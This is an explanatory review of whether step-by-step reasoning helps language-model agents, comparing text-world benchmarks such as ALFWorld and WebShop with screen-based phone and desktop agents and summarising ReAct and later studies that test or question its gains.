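# Chain-of-thought reasoning in interactive agents: text worlds compared with graphical interfaces

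## What does it mean for an agent to think step by step, and what changes when it sees a screen?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions to reach a goal. The model reads a description of its situation, writes a command, reads the result and repeats. Chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer or action. Researchers first combined agents with chain of thought in text worlds, which are environments that describe their state in words and accept typed commands. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found that agents in these worlds completed more tasks when they wrote down their reasoning than when they wrote only commands.

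Many newer agents operate a phone or computer through its graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of icons, menus and buttons. They rely on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. The evidence that chain-of-thought reasoning helps is more mixed for these agents. Zhang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agents?*, report gains for some models and losses for others. An explanation of why text worlds and GUIs might differ can start from the loop they share.

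### The agent loop

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, write the loop down for GUI agents, in a notation that fits text worlds equally well. An instruction ℓ states the goal. At step t the environment is in some state s_t, and the agent receives an observation o_t of that state, which may be a paragraph of text or a screenshot. The agent produces an action a_t, the environment moves to a new state, and a new observation o_{t+1} arrives. Everything before the current step makes up the history:

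h_t = (o_0, a_0, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

The model is the policy, π(a_t | ℓ, h_t, o_t), which assigns a probability to each possible action a_t given the goal ℓ, the history h_t and the current observation o_t. The loop stops when the agent succeeds, declares itself finished or runs out of steps. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allowed 15 steps in its desktop experiments. The reward often comes only at the end, and is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

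This set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the observation o_t shows only part of the state s_t. In the simulated household of *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), an agent in front of a closed fridge reads that the fridge is closed and can learn what is inside only by opening it. A phone screenshot shows one app at one scroll position, so it doesn't show the message that the agent sent from another app a minute earlier.

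An agent needs its history, but designers often shorten it to save space. In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) gave their Android agent a description of the current screen and a list of its past actions, but not the earlier screens. An agent set up this way loses a price it saw two screens ago unless the text it receives at later steps includes that price.

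### Thoughts as actions

*ReAct* fits reasoning into the loop with a small change. Let A be the set of actions that the environment accepts and L the set of all possible pieces of language. The agent may now choose from the enlarged set Â = A ∪ L. Yao and colleagues call a choice from L a thought. It does nothing to the environment and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the context c_t, the record of observations and actions that the model reads before its next choice:

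c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t), where â_t is the thought

One of their examples from the household game shows this. The agent has to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. In its first thought, it splits the task into finding a lettuce, washing it in the sink and carrying it to the table. In its second, it lists the places where lettuce is likely to be and decides to start with the fridge. The game returns "OK." after each thought, and its state doesn't change. But the agent's context now contains a plan and a ranking of places to look, and its next command depends on that context.

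In the notation above, an agent without reasoning draws a_t directly from π(a_t | ℓ, h_t, o_t). An agent with reasoning first draws a thought z_t from the same inputs, then draws its action from π(a_t | ℓ, h_t, o_t, z_t). Yao and colleagues argue that the direct mapping from context to action is hard to learn when it is "highly implicit and requires extensive computation". Writing out a thought does some of that computation before the agent chooses an action. But the action depends on z_t whether or not z_t is correct, so a mistaken thought can lead to a wrong action, and the model can still choose a wrong action after a correct thought.

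Designers choose how often an agent thinks. In the household game and online shopping, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to insert a thought, so thoughts are sparse. *GUI-Libra* puts a reasoning trace before the action in its training examples.

### Prompted reasoning and thinking mode

There are two main ways to get a model to reason, and the evidence on text worlds comes mostly from one and the evidence on screens mostly from the other.

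Prompted reasoning needs no further training. *ReAct* used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without changing its weights. Yao and colleagues solved a few tasks by hand, wrote their own thoughts between the actions, and put the results in the prompt as examples for the model to follow. They gave it two solved tasks for each type of household job and one for shopping. Auto-GPT, an open-source agent program, is more regimented. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested a version in which the model writes "Thoughts", "Reasoning", "Plan" and "Criticism" at every step.

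Developers train some models to reason at length before answering, in a thinking mode that the user switches on. Zhang and colleagues trace the first commercial models of this kind to OpenAI's o1 series in 2024. Their study compares models with and without this capability. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and then on, with a budget of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the reasoning. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they compared two separate releases, which may differ in more than their reasoning.

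Developers can also train a model specifically to reason about screens. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang and colleagues first use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of reasoning followed by an action. They then apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes the better ones more likely. The reasoning in their examples averages 210 tokens per step, compared with 11 for the comparable text in AndroidControl, an older dataset of phone tasks.

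A text-world result from 2022 and a phone result from 2026 differ in the interface the agent uses, how it came to reason, and usually the model. A difference between the two results therefore does not by itself show that the screen caused it.

### Buying a shirt, in text and on a screen

Suppose an agent is told to buy a blue cotton shirt in size M for less than $30. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated online shop that can present such a task as text. The shirt's details are invented, but the format follows a worked example in the *ReAct* prompt.

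The agent writes search[blue cotton shirt] and gets back a list of products, each with a code, a title and a price. It picks one, and the product page arrives in roughly this form:

```
color [white][blue][black]
size [S][M][L]
Men's Crew Shirt, 100% Cotton
Price: $24.99
[Description] [Features] [Reviews] [Buy Now]
```

The agent might reasonably think at this point that the shirt matches the request because it is cotton, costs less than $30 and comes in blue and in M. It then writes click[blue], and the shop returns a sentence confirming the click. Two more commands, click[M] and click[Buy Now], complete the purchase.

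WebShop scores the purchase with a formula:

r = r_type × (|U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price]) / (|U_att| + |U_opt| + 1)

U_att and U_opt are the attributes and options specified in the instruction, and Y_att and Y_opt are those of the purchased product. The bracketed term is 1 if the price y_price is within the limit u_price and 0 otherwise, and r_type lowers the score if the agent buys the wrong kind of product. The shirt task has one attribute (cotton), two options (blue and M) and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys the right shirt in white matches cotton, M and the price limit, so it scores 3/4. The success rate counts only purchases with r = 1, so the white shirt counts as a failure.

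The same page can also be shown as a screenshot, 1,280 pixels wide and 800 high. It shows a photograph of the shirt, three small coloured squares, a closed menu labelled "Select size", a purchase button and a banner about free delivery. The model can write the same thought as before, but the agent's command now has to be something like click(412, 506).

In the text version, the model could copy the word "blue" into its command. The click coordinates, 412 and 506, are not in the picture, so the model has to work them out from the position of the blue square. If the square is 24 pixels wide, a click 13 pixels to the side of its centre misses. Any confirmation of the colour choice is a thin outline around one of the squares in the next screenshot. Choosing the size takes two clicks, one to open the menu and one on M, and M appears on the screen only after the first click has worked.

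### What the text version supplies for free

In WebShop, Yao and colleagues knew that they were leaving this work out. Their shop also exists as an ordinary web page, and they note that one could train agents on its raw pixels. But they regarded that as "a very low-level non-semantic action space", and they trained and tested all their models on the text version.

The text version gives each object a name that the agent can reuse in commands. If the household game's text includes "mug 1", the agent can write "take mug 1". Designers have also decided in advance which facts matter. WebShop's text mode removes extraneous material from the page, and the household game uses templates that list the objects in view but omit details such as shadows and wallpaper patterns. A screenshot is unfiltered, so it includes details such as a delivery banner.

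In a text world, the valid actions are few, or the environment can at least list them. WebShop accepts a search on the search page and a click on a named button everywhere else. One household-robot prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) offers ten skills, such as take, open and heat. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a science laboratory with about 200,000 combinations of action and object at each step. Most of them are meaningless, but the simulator can list the valid ones. The shirt screenshot has 1,024,000 pixels to click on. Many of them are equivalent, since a button covers thousands, but the image doesn't mark which ones.

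Text worlds also give feedback in words. The household game answers a failed command with "Nothing happens", which tells the agent that the command failed but, as Shridhar and colleagues point out, gives it nothing useful for correcting the mistake. An agent using a screen may have to compare two nearly identical pictures to find out that its click missed.

Shridhar and colleagues use a household environment that exists both as a text game and as a 3D simulation. To run a text-trained agent in the 3D version, they had to add two components that the text game doesn't need. An object detector turns each image into sentences like those in the text game, and a controller turns a command such as "go to" into a series of small movements and turns.

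### Ways of showing a screen to a model

Designers of GUI agents can restore some of this help, for example by giving the agent the accessibility tree, a structured text list of the elements on a screen that the operating system or browser supplies. In the Android version that Li and colleagues use, each entry gives the element's type, text, description, position and tags such as "clickable" or "checked". Their screens average around 200 elements, so they keep only those with text, plus switches and text fields. If the shop's developer has labelled the blue square "blue", the agent gets a line of text much like WebShop's. Otherwise, the filter removes the square and the agent cannot select it.

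*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists other drawbacks of structured text. It is often hard to obtain on iOS and in desktop programs, it is long, and it leaves out layout, images and icons.

Set-of-mark prompting is a compromise between text and images. The agent receives a screenshot with numbered labels drawn on its elements, and it answers with a number instead of a coordinate. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) introduced the method for images in general and argued that earlier kinds of visual mark were not easily "speakable" for a language model. With numbered labels, the model can simply write "Click 14." But the software that draws the labels has to locate the elements first, so part of the problem moves from the model to that software.

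With a plain screenshot, the model must do its own grounding, which means finding the place on the screen that a description refers to. Cheng and colleagues train a model to answer an instruction with text such as click(0.49, 0.40), where the numbers are fractions of the screen's width and height. Other agents give pixel coordinates or a box around the element. Grounding needs only the instruction and the current screen, so researchers can test it separately from planning and memory, as one of the benchmarks below does.

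### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from seven benchmarks. In an interactive benchmark, the agent acts in a running environment and is scored on whether it completes the task. A static benchmark shows the agent recorded screens one at a time and compares each response with a recorded answer, so it can count a sensible alternative as an error.

The text worlds are all interactive:

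- **ALFWorld** is the simulated household. It has six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and the usual test consists of 134 games set in rooms that did not appear in training. Some tasks offer more than 50 places to look.
- **WebShop** is the online shop, with 1.18 million products taken from Amazon and 12,087 instructions written by crowdworkers. The agent moves between search, results, product and detail pages until it buys something.
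- **ScienceWorld** sets 30 tasks from the elementary-school science curriculum in ten connected locations. In one of them the agent must find a metal fork, wire it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb to see whether it conducts electricity, and put it in the matching box. Wang and colleagues give partial credit for steps along the way.

Two of the screen benchmarks are static:

- **ScreenSpot**, which Cheng and colleagues published with *SeeClick*, tests grounding alone, on more than 600 screenshots from phones, computers and websites. An answer counts as correct if the point lies inside the target's box. *GUI-Actor* (2025) counts 1,272 instructions and describes two successors: ScreenSpot-v2, which corrects faulty annotations, and ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screens from professional software.
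- **AndroidControl** is the dataset of Li and colleagues, with 15,283 human demonstrations in 833 Android apps. Each demonstration has a high-level instruction for the whole task and a low-level one for every step. *AMEX* (2024) illustrates the difference with a request to change a profile name, as against an order to click the profile element at the bottom right of the screen. The low-level order already contains much of what a thought would have to work out, so it leaves less for reasoning to add.

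The other two are interactive:

- **AndroidWorld** runs 116 tasks in 20 real apps on an emulated phone. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, fill in names, dates and other details at random for each run, and supply both a screenshot and a tree of screen elements. To check success, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains, the benchmark inspects the phone's internal state, for example whether a text message exists in the message database.
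- **OSWorld** has 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop, with programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP, and some tasks span several of them. The agent receives a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both, and controls the mouse and keyboard through short pieces of code. Xie and colleagues wrote a checking script for each task, and a few tasks are impossible on purpose, so that the right answer is to report failure.

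## How much does step-by-step reasoning help in text worlds, and what do the thoughts do?

Much of the case for reasoning in text worlds rests on one experiment from 2022. Yao and colleagues had a language model play ALFWorld's household games, using prompts with written thoughts or prompts with only commands. The model completed 71% of the test games with the best prompt that included thoughts and 45% with the best command-only prompt. In other text worlds, the same group and later researchers have found effects ranging from large gains to none.

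### The ReAct experiments

For their ALFWorld prompts, Yao and colleagues randomly picked three solved games for each task type and put two of them in each prompt. Using every pair in both orders gave six prompts per task type, and PaLM-540B played all the test games with each of the six. The model always chose the most probable next token, so differences between trials came from the prompts, not random sampling.

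The action-only prompts contained the same solutions with the thoughts deleted, so both agents saw the same games, commands and replies, and a lucky choice of examples would have helped both. But deleting a thought also removes facts, such as a list of places where lettuce is likely to be, and shortens the prompt. The comparison therefore measures the total effect of the thoughts and doesn't show how much comes from the reasoning, the facts or the longer prompt. In the appendix, the action-only prompt for the cleaning task still contains one thought by mistake. If PaLM received that version, the thought probably helped the action-only agent.

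The six trials with thoughts averaged 57%, and the worst of them (48%) beat the best action-only trial. The relative gain from thoughts ranged from 33% to 90% across the six pairs of trials and averaged 62%, so the average action-only score was roughly 35%. Thoughts therefore added about 22 points on average, slightly less than the 26-point gap between the best trial of each kind.

Thoughts helped most in games where the agent had to heat something (96% success with thoughts against 74% without, taking the best prompts) or cool something (86% against 67%). They made little difference when it only had to move one object (92% against 88%), and none when it had to find and move two (41% with or without thoughts).

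The simple averages of these task-type scores are 75% with thoughts and 64% without, and the latter is far above the overall score of 45% without thoughts. This is probably because each type's score comes from the best prompt for that type, while the overall score comes from one set of prompts used throughout. If so, someone who tuned the prompt separately for each task type would see thoughts add about 11 points instead of 26.

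Yao and colleagues also compared both agents with BUTLER, which had learned by imitating 100,000 expert solutions for each task type and completed 37% of the games. Even the agent without thoughts, a large language model given two worked examples, beat BUTLER, so part of ReAct's lead over BUTLER does not come from reasoning. Micheli and Fleuret had done much better than BUTLER by training the small language model GPT-2 on 3,553 games, but Yao and colleagues left that agent out because it had trained on all task types together.

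On 500 of WebShop's shopping instructions, the results were:

| Agent | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action-only prompt | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| Prompt with thoughts | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

Thoughts raised the success rate by ten points but raised the average score, which gives partial credit, by only four. That would make sense if thoughts mostly corrected the last wrong detail of a purchase that was already nearly right.

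In one example the difference was much larger. The instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The action-only agent bought the first search result, an $85 pack of 100 strawberry banana crisps, and scored 0.125. The agent with thoughts compared three results in writing, rejected the strawberry ones and opened the page of a product that came in apple cinnamon. It then wrongly wrote that the pack of 6 was a good choice, but clicked on the pack of 16 and got full marks.

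The gains were much smaller when the agent answered questions by searching Wikipedia with text commands. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one article, thoughts raised accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4%. On Fever, where the agent checks whether a claim is true, they raised it from 58.9% to 60.9%. Yao and colleagues allowed only seven steps on HotpotQA and five on Fever, while an ALFWorld game can take an expert more than 50. Thoughts may have helped less because a short task gives an agent less to keep track of.

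### One game, with and without thoughts

Yao and colleagues describe four uses of thoughts in the household game: splitting the goal into parts, tracking which parts are done, choosing the next part, and drawing on common sense about where objects usually are. In *Towards Autonomous Agents*, Dutta and Hsiao (2024) apply the same four labels to the thoughts in one of the ReAct prompts, where the agent has to heat an object.

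All four appear in a test game where the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. With thoughts, it solved the game in sixteen commands:

| Thought (shortened) | Its work | Commands that followed |
|---|---|---|
| I need to find and take a knife, clean it in the sink, then put it on a countertop. | Splits the goal | None |
| A knife is likely to be in a cabinet, a drawer, on a countertop and so on. I can start with cabinet 1. | Recalls where objects usually are | Visits to eleven places, the last of them countertop 2 |
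| I have found a knife. Next, I need to take it. | Tracks what is done, chooses the next subgoal | Take the knife |
| I have taken it. Next, I need to go to the sink and clean it. | Tracks what is done, chooses the next subgoal | Go to the sink, clean the knife |
| I have cleaned it. Next, I need to put it on countertop 1. | Tracks what is done, chooses the next subgoal | Go to countertop 1, put the knife down |

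The thought about likely places didn't help in this game. It listed the cabinets first, and the agent visited six cabinets and three drawers, without opening any of the closed ones, before it reached a countertop. The action-only agent went straight to the countertops and saw the knife after two commands.

But the action-only agent never finished the task. After taking the knife, it went to countertop 1 and tried to clean the knife in the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens" because the agent was not at the sink. The command "go to sinkbasin 1" would have fixed this. Instead, the agent went to countertop 3 and tried to take a second knife, then went to countertop 2 and tried to take the knife it was already holding. It returned to countertop 1, tried to clean the knife again, and repeated this sequence until the game ended.

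The action-only agent lacked the fourth thought in the table. That thought follows entirely from text that both agents had, since the game had confirmed that the knife was in hand. Writing it down put the current state and the next step right before the model had to choose a command.

Yao and colleagues also edited an agent's thoughts by hand. In a game the agent was failing, they deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one, and the agent then succeeded. This shows that the agent's commands depended on its thoughts, at least in that game. It is weaker evidence of how much reasoning the model did, because the hints also gave it new information.

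### Robots that read about their surroundings

Two robotics projects at Google prepared the ground for ReAct. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used a language model to choose what a kitchen robot should do next. Their system, SayCan, has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At each step it picks the skill π with the highest value of

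p(ℓ_π | i) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

Here i is the user's instruction, ℓ_π is the skill's description, s is the current state of the world and c_π means that the skill succeeds. The language model provides the first factor, the probability that the skill is a sensible next step. A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the second from the camera image, the probability that the skill would work in the current state. Picking up an apple scores low when no apple is in view, even if the language model gives it a high probability.

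In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a correct series of skills for 84% of 101 instructions and carried out 74% successfully. Without the second factor, the share of correct plans fell to 67%. The drop was larger, from 64% to 18%, on instructions where the right plan depended on how much of the job was already done.

SayCan's language model gets no input from the camera, whose images affect the decision only through a number. After each step, the system adds the chosen skill to the prompt whether or not it worked. If the robot drops a can, the prompt still lists picking it up as a step taken. Ahn and colleagues also tried a form of chain of thought, in which the model wrote an explanation before its plan. When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, this version chose lime soda, although SayCan without the explanation struggles with negation. They reported a few such successes but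 no success rate.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) closed this gap by turning perception into sentences and adding them to the prompt while the robot worked. Some sentences stated whether the last skill had succeeded, according to a classifier applied to the scene, and others listed the objects in view.

They compared this with SayCan in 120 kitchen trials, some of which people deliberately disrupted:

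| Feedback in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (SayCan) | 30.8% |
| Whether the last skill succeeded | 48.7% |
| Success and visible objects | 60.4% |

Much of the gain came from the disrupted trials. When people interfered, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks, while the robot with success feedback completed 44% because it could read that a skill had failed and try again. People supplied the object lists in the kitchen, so these results assume near-perfect object recognition.

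A second robot, which sorted and stacked things on a table, used an automatic object detector. It succeeded in 20% of trials with a single list of objects at the start, and in 90% with both an updated list and success reports after every step. Each of its two tasks had only ten runs per condition. Huang and colleagues found that the language model sometimes ignored even good feedback and proposed skills involving objects that weren't there.

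Most of the text that helped these robots came from outside the language model and gave it information it couldn't otherwise have, such as the fact that the gripper had missed. ALFWorld prints this kind of information after every command, so a thought in ALFWorld has to be useful in some other way.

Yao and colleagues tested what that might be by rewriting the thoughts in the same solved games in what they regarded as the style of *Inner Monologue*. The new thoughts only split the current goal and named the current subgoal, often repeating it word for word after each command. They didn't note when a subgoal was complete, work out the next one or suggest where an object might be. The best trial with these thoughts reached 53%, compared with 71% for the full thoughts and 45% for none. Averaged over the six prompts, the gap was smaller, with 57% for the full thoughts and 48% for the restricted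 ones.

So simple reminders of the current subgoal may account for some of the gain, and tracking, choosing and common sense for more of it. The restricted thoughts did better on the cleaning tasks, however (68% against 58%). Even so, the agent using them failed the knife game. Its first thought was that it needed to find "a clean knife", which left out the washing. It put the dirty knife on the countertop and then kept repeating the same command. Yao and colleagues suspect that the wording led the model to treat the knife as already clean.

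This experiment doesn't show that ReAct would beat *Inner Monologue* on a real robot. The restricted version copied the style of the text but did not use the success detector or the object lists, which were responsible for the improvement in the kitchen.

### Scores from 2022 to 2024

The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. Yao and colleagues also ran their best ALFWorld prompts on a version of GPT-3, which scored 78%, compared with 71% for PaLM. They reported no action-only score for GPT-3, so the result shows that the prompts worked on another model but not how much the thoughts contributed to GPT-3's score.

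*InterAct* (Chen and Chang, 2023) raised a ReAct agent's success rate from 73% to 98% by fixing particular mistakes in its thoughts. In one game, the agent had to find a pan. It saw "pot 1", wrote that it had found a pan, and tried to take a pan that wasn't there. In another, it had to put two pillows on a sofa. Both were on an armchair, but after moving one, the agent wrote that it had already visited the armchair and should look elsewhere. It gave up more than 30 steps later.

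Chen and Chang added ChatGPT as a "checker" that tells similar objects apart, and this change alone brought the score to 86%. They also used it as a "sorter" that ranks likely places, and rewrote the examples so that the agent went back to places where it had seen a second object. The pan and pillow games had both gone wrong because of a false thought, which the agent acted on as readily as a true one.

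Smaller models gained less from the same prompts. Dutta and Hsiao gave ReAct prompts to eight open models and measured success rates from 8% for Llama-2-7B to 62% for Gemma-2-9B-it. Each model played for twelve hours, so they didn't all attempt the same number of games. Some models repeated one command for all 50 steps, and some picked up a hand towel when the task asked for a cloth.

In the Wikipedia experiments, too, small models could use thoughts, but a few examples in a prompt were not enough to teach them how. When Yao and colleagues prompted versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters on HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than answering directly, reasoning without searching, or searching without reasoning. After they trained those models on 3,000 successful ReAct solutions, ReAct did better than all three.

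### Recent comparisons and current scores

More recently, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, compared two open models with and without chain of thought in three text worlds. The figures below are averages of three runs. They are success rates in per cent, except for ScienceWorld, where they are average scores out of 100.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, without | Qwen3-8B, with | Olmo-3-7B, without | Olmo-3-7B, with |
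|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 32.6 | 50.0 | 0.7 | 11.9 |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 24.9 | 39.3 | 0.3 | 10.9 |
| WebShop | 18.2 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 17.0 | 18.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |

Reasoning helped again in ALFWorld, four years later and with much smaller models, though the gain of 11 to 17 points is somewhat below the average for PaLM. The ScienceWorld gains are smaller than the variation between runs. In WebShop, reasoning had added ten points for PaLM but made Qwen3-8B slightly worse, by more than the variation between runs. The two studies used different models and prompts, so this reversal has no single obvious cause. Reasoning does not always help in text worlds, and an average over them depends heavily on whether it includes ALFWorld.

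Training changes these scores far more than reasoning does. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate expert actions, its success rate in ALFWorld's familiar rooms rose to 86%, although the training data contained no written reasoning.

They reached 96% by adding two stages. Before imitation, the model saw an expert's action and one of its own in random order. It reasoned about them and earned a reward for picking the expert's. After imitation, it practised in the game with reinforcement learning. The same agent completed 92% of the games in new rooms and 43% of the WebShop tasks, and scored 35 out of 100 in ScienceWorld.

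*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores for models that write their reasoning before each answer. During training, the model diagnoses a failed attempt, restarts from the step where it went wrong, and learns from the corrected version. Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, reached an average reward of 0.96 out of 1 on the text version of ALFWorld. The best ScienceWorld result was 0.40, from a model with seven billion parameters. Shi and colleagues didn't test their agents without reasoning, so these scores don't show how much the reasoning helped.

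These recent figures all come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. They do show that ALFWorld has become too easy to reveal much about trained agents, because an agent that already completes 96% of the games can gain at most four points from better reasoning. ScienceWorld still leaves small models plenty of room to improve.

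## Is it the reasoning that produces the gain in text worlds?

Yao and colleagues' prompts scored 71% in ALFWorld with thoughts and 45% without, a gap they attributed to reasoning. Later work casts doubt on that explanation. Researchers at Arizona State University rewrote the thoughts in the ReAct prompts and found that many of the changes did little harm to performance. Another group trained agents to reason before acting and found that the agents improved about as much when made to skip the reasoning.

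### Rewriting the ReAct prompts

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) kept the ALFWorld household games the same and changed only the solved examples in the prompt. They varied where the thoughts appear, what they contain and how closely the examples resemble the task. A follow-up, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added a command-only prompt and the WebShop benchmark. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 ALFWorld games under each prompt, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60 to save money.

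To change the position of the thoughts, the researchers gathered all the thoughts in an example into one opening plan. To change their content, they replaced every thought with a placebo sentence telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. To change how similar the examples were to the task, they took both examples from another type of task, so an agent asked to clean something saw two examples of cooling. The table gives success rates in per cent.

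| Model | No thoughts | Thoughts between commands | One opening plan | Placebo thoughts | Usual thoughts, examples of another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

The GPT-4 row is the strongest evidence against ReAct. GPT-4 scored 43 points lower with thoughts than without them, and the margin of error with 60 games is only about 13 points either way. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 Instruct scored higher with thoughts, but chance could explain those gains. None of the four models clearly reproduced the gain that Yao and colleagues found with PaLM.

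Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the thoughts contribute little and that success depends on examples closely resembling the task. Their results only partly support the claim about thoughts. An opening plan is also written reasoning, and three of the four models did better with one than with the command-only prompt, by 7 to 18 points. The content of the thoughts also affected Claude 3 Opus's performance, which fell from 57% to 30% with placebo thoughts, lower than with no thoughts.

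One of their games suggests that thoughts between commands can do harm by giving the agent more chances to reason its way out of a correct command. The agent had to put a pencil it was holding on a shelf. At the first shelf, it wrote that the shelf was empty, so it needed to find another. At the second, it wrote that a mug was already there, so it needed an empty one. After more thoughts like these, it decided that nowhere in the room would accept the pencil. With an opening plan, the agent solved the same game.

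The large drop in the last column can't explain ReAct's original advantage, because Yao and colleagues gave both of their agents the same solved games, so both had examples equally similar to the task. Bhambri and colleagues report no command-only scores with mismatched examples, so it is unclear whether the score of an agent without thoughts would have dropped as much.

Some of the collapse may also occur because the agent hasn't seen the commands it needs. The prompt doesn't list the available commands, so an agent that has seen only examples of cooling doesn't know how to write a cleaning command. But missing commands can't explain all of the collapse. Placing two objects takes the same commands as placing one, yet GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate at placing two fell from 52% to 9% when its examples showed how to place one.

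Two other results deserve less weight. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped to 1.6% when the researchers replaced object names in the prompt with synonyms. But in the printed prompt, the replacement also changed letters inside other words, turning "open" into "oballpointpen" and "potato" into "saucepanato". An agent that copied the example would have sent a command the game couldn't parse.

In WebShop, no model succeeded on more than 9% of the instructions, whereas PaLM succeeded on 40% in 2022, so there was little room for thoughts to raise or lower the success rate. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the rates were lower because their randomly drawn instructions were less like the example in the prompt. That seems unlikely to matter so much, since Yao and colleagues also used a single example for 500 instructions.

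These experiments also provide little evidence about models trained to reason, because none of the models tested had that training and the researchers capped each reply at 100 tokens. The scores depended heavily on format. GPT-4o scored zero in ALFWorld because it wrapped its commands in explanations that the game rejected. The Claude models scored zero until the prompt told them to give one action and no extra information, which may have discouraged them from writing thoughts. The experiments do show that a prompt format designed for PaLM works badly with later chat models.

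### The same agent with its reasoning skipped

A cleaner test is to switch one trained model's reasoning on and off. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this at successive checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL, a test of calling software tools. They trained some models to imitate successful solutions collected with GPT-5.4 and others with reinforcement learning.

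Normally, the model writes its reasoning, then a tag that opens the action, then the action. The researchers could also make the model name an action immediately by inserting that tag at the start of the reply. They call the result a prompt action because the model bases it only on the prompt, which contains the task, the recent history and the current observation. A reasoned action is one the model gives after writing its reasoning. Both kinds of action come from the same model weights.

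This makes it possible to split the gain from training into two parts. Let P_k be the success rate with prompt actions at checkpoint k, and R_k the rate with reasoned actions. Then

R_k − R_0 = (P_k − P_0) + [(R_k − P_k) − (R_0 − P_0)]

The first part is the improvement without reasoning. The part in square brackets is how much training increases the advantage of reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lifts an agent from 50% to 80% when it reasons and from 40% to 70% when it doesn't. Reasoning adds ten points both before and after training, so the part in brackets is zero, and the agent makes the full 30-point gain even without reasoning.

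The results roughly followed this pattern. On examples held back from training, immediate actions and reasoned actions both matched the reference action more often as training went on, improving in parallel, and they also agreed with each other more often. On unseen tasks, the gap in success between the two modes stayed about the same. GPT-5.4, asked which of the two actions was better, preferred the reasoned one at a steady rate. The researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 93.

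Reasoning still helps these agents in text worlds at every stage of training. But the size of an agent's improvement doesn't show that reasoning caused it, because most of the improvement can remain when the agent acts without reasoning. Comparing performance with and without reasoning may even overstate its benefit, since a model trained always to reason first was not trained to answer directly.

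The written reasoning could still have mattered during training, by teaching the model things it later uses without writing them down. A comparison with agents trained only on actions would help settle this. Such agents can do well, as Qwen3-8B did in ALFWorld after imitating actions alone.

### Giving the agent someone else's reasoning

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the model follows the prompt or the reasoning when the two disagree. They replaced the model's own reasoning with a reasoning trace that it had produced for a different prompt and that led to a different action. They cut this trace off at various points, added the tag that opens the action, and recorded what the model did.

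In all three environments and under both kinds of training, later checkpoints followed the inserted trace less often and kept to their original prompt action more often. The researchers take this as a sign that training ties the action more closely to the prompt.

On a more favourable reading, a good agent should ignore a trace from a random other game, which may be about lettuce when the task is about a pencil. Liu and colleagues, a separate group, counted this kind of resistance as a success in *Agentic Critical Training*. In 400 cases, they inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse of two ALFWorld actions. The original model followed the bad argument 82% of the time, compared with 28% after the training stage in which it practised judging between actions. A test with conflicting traces can't by itself show whether an agent ignores reasoning or recognises bad reasoning.

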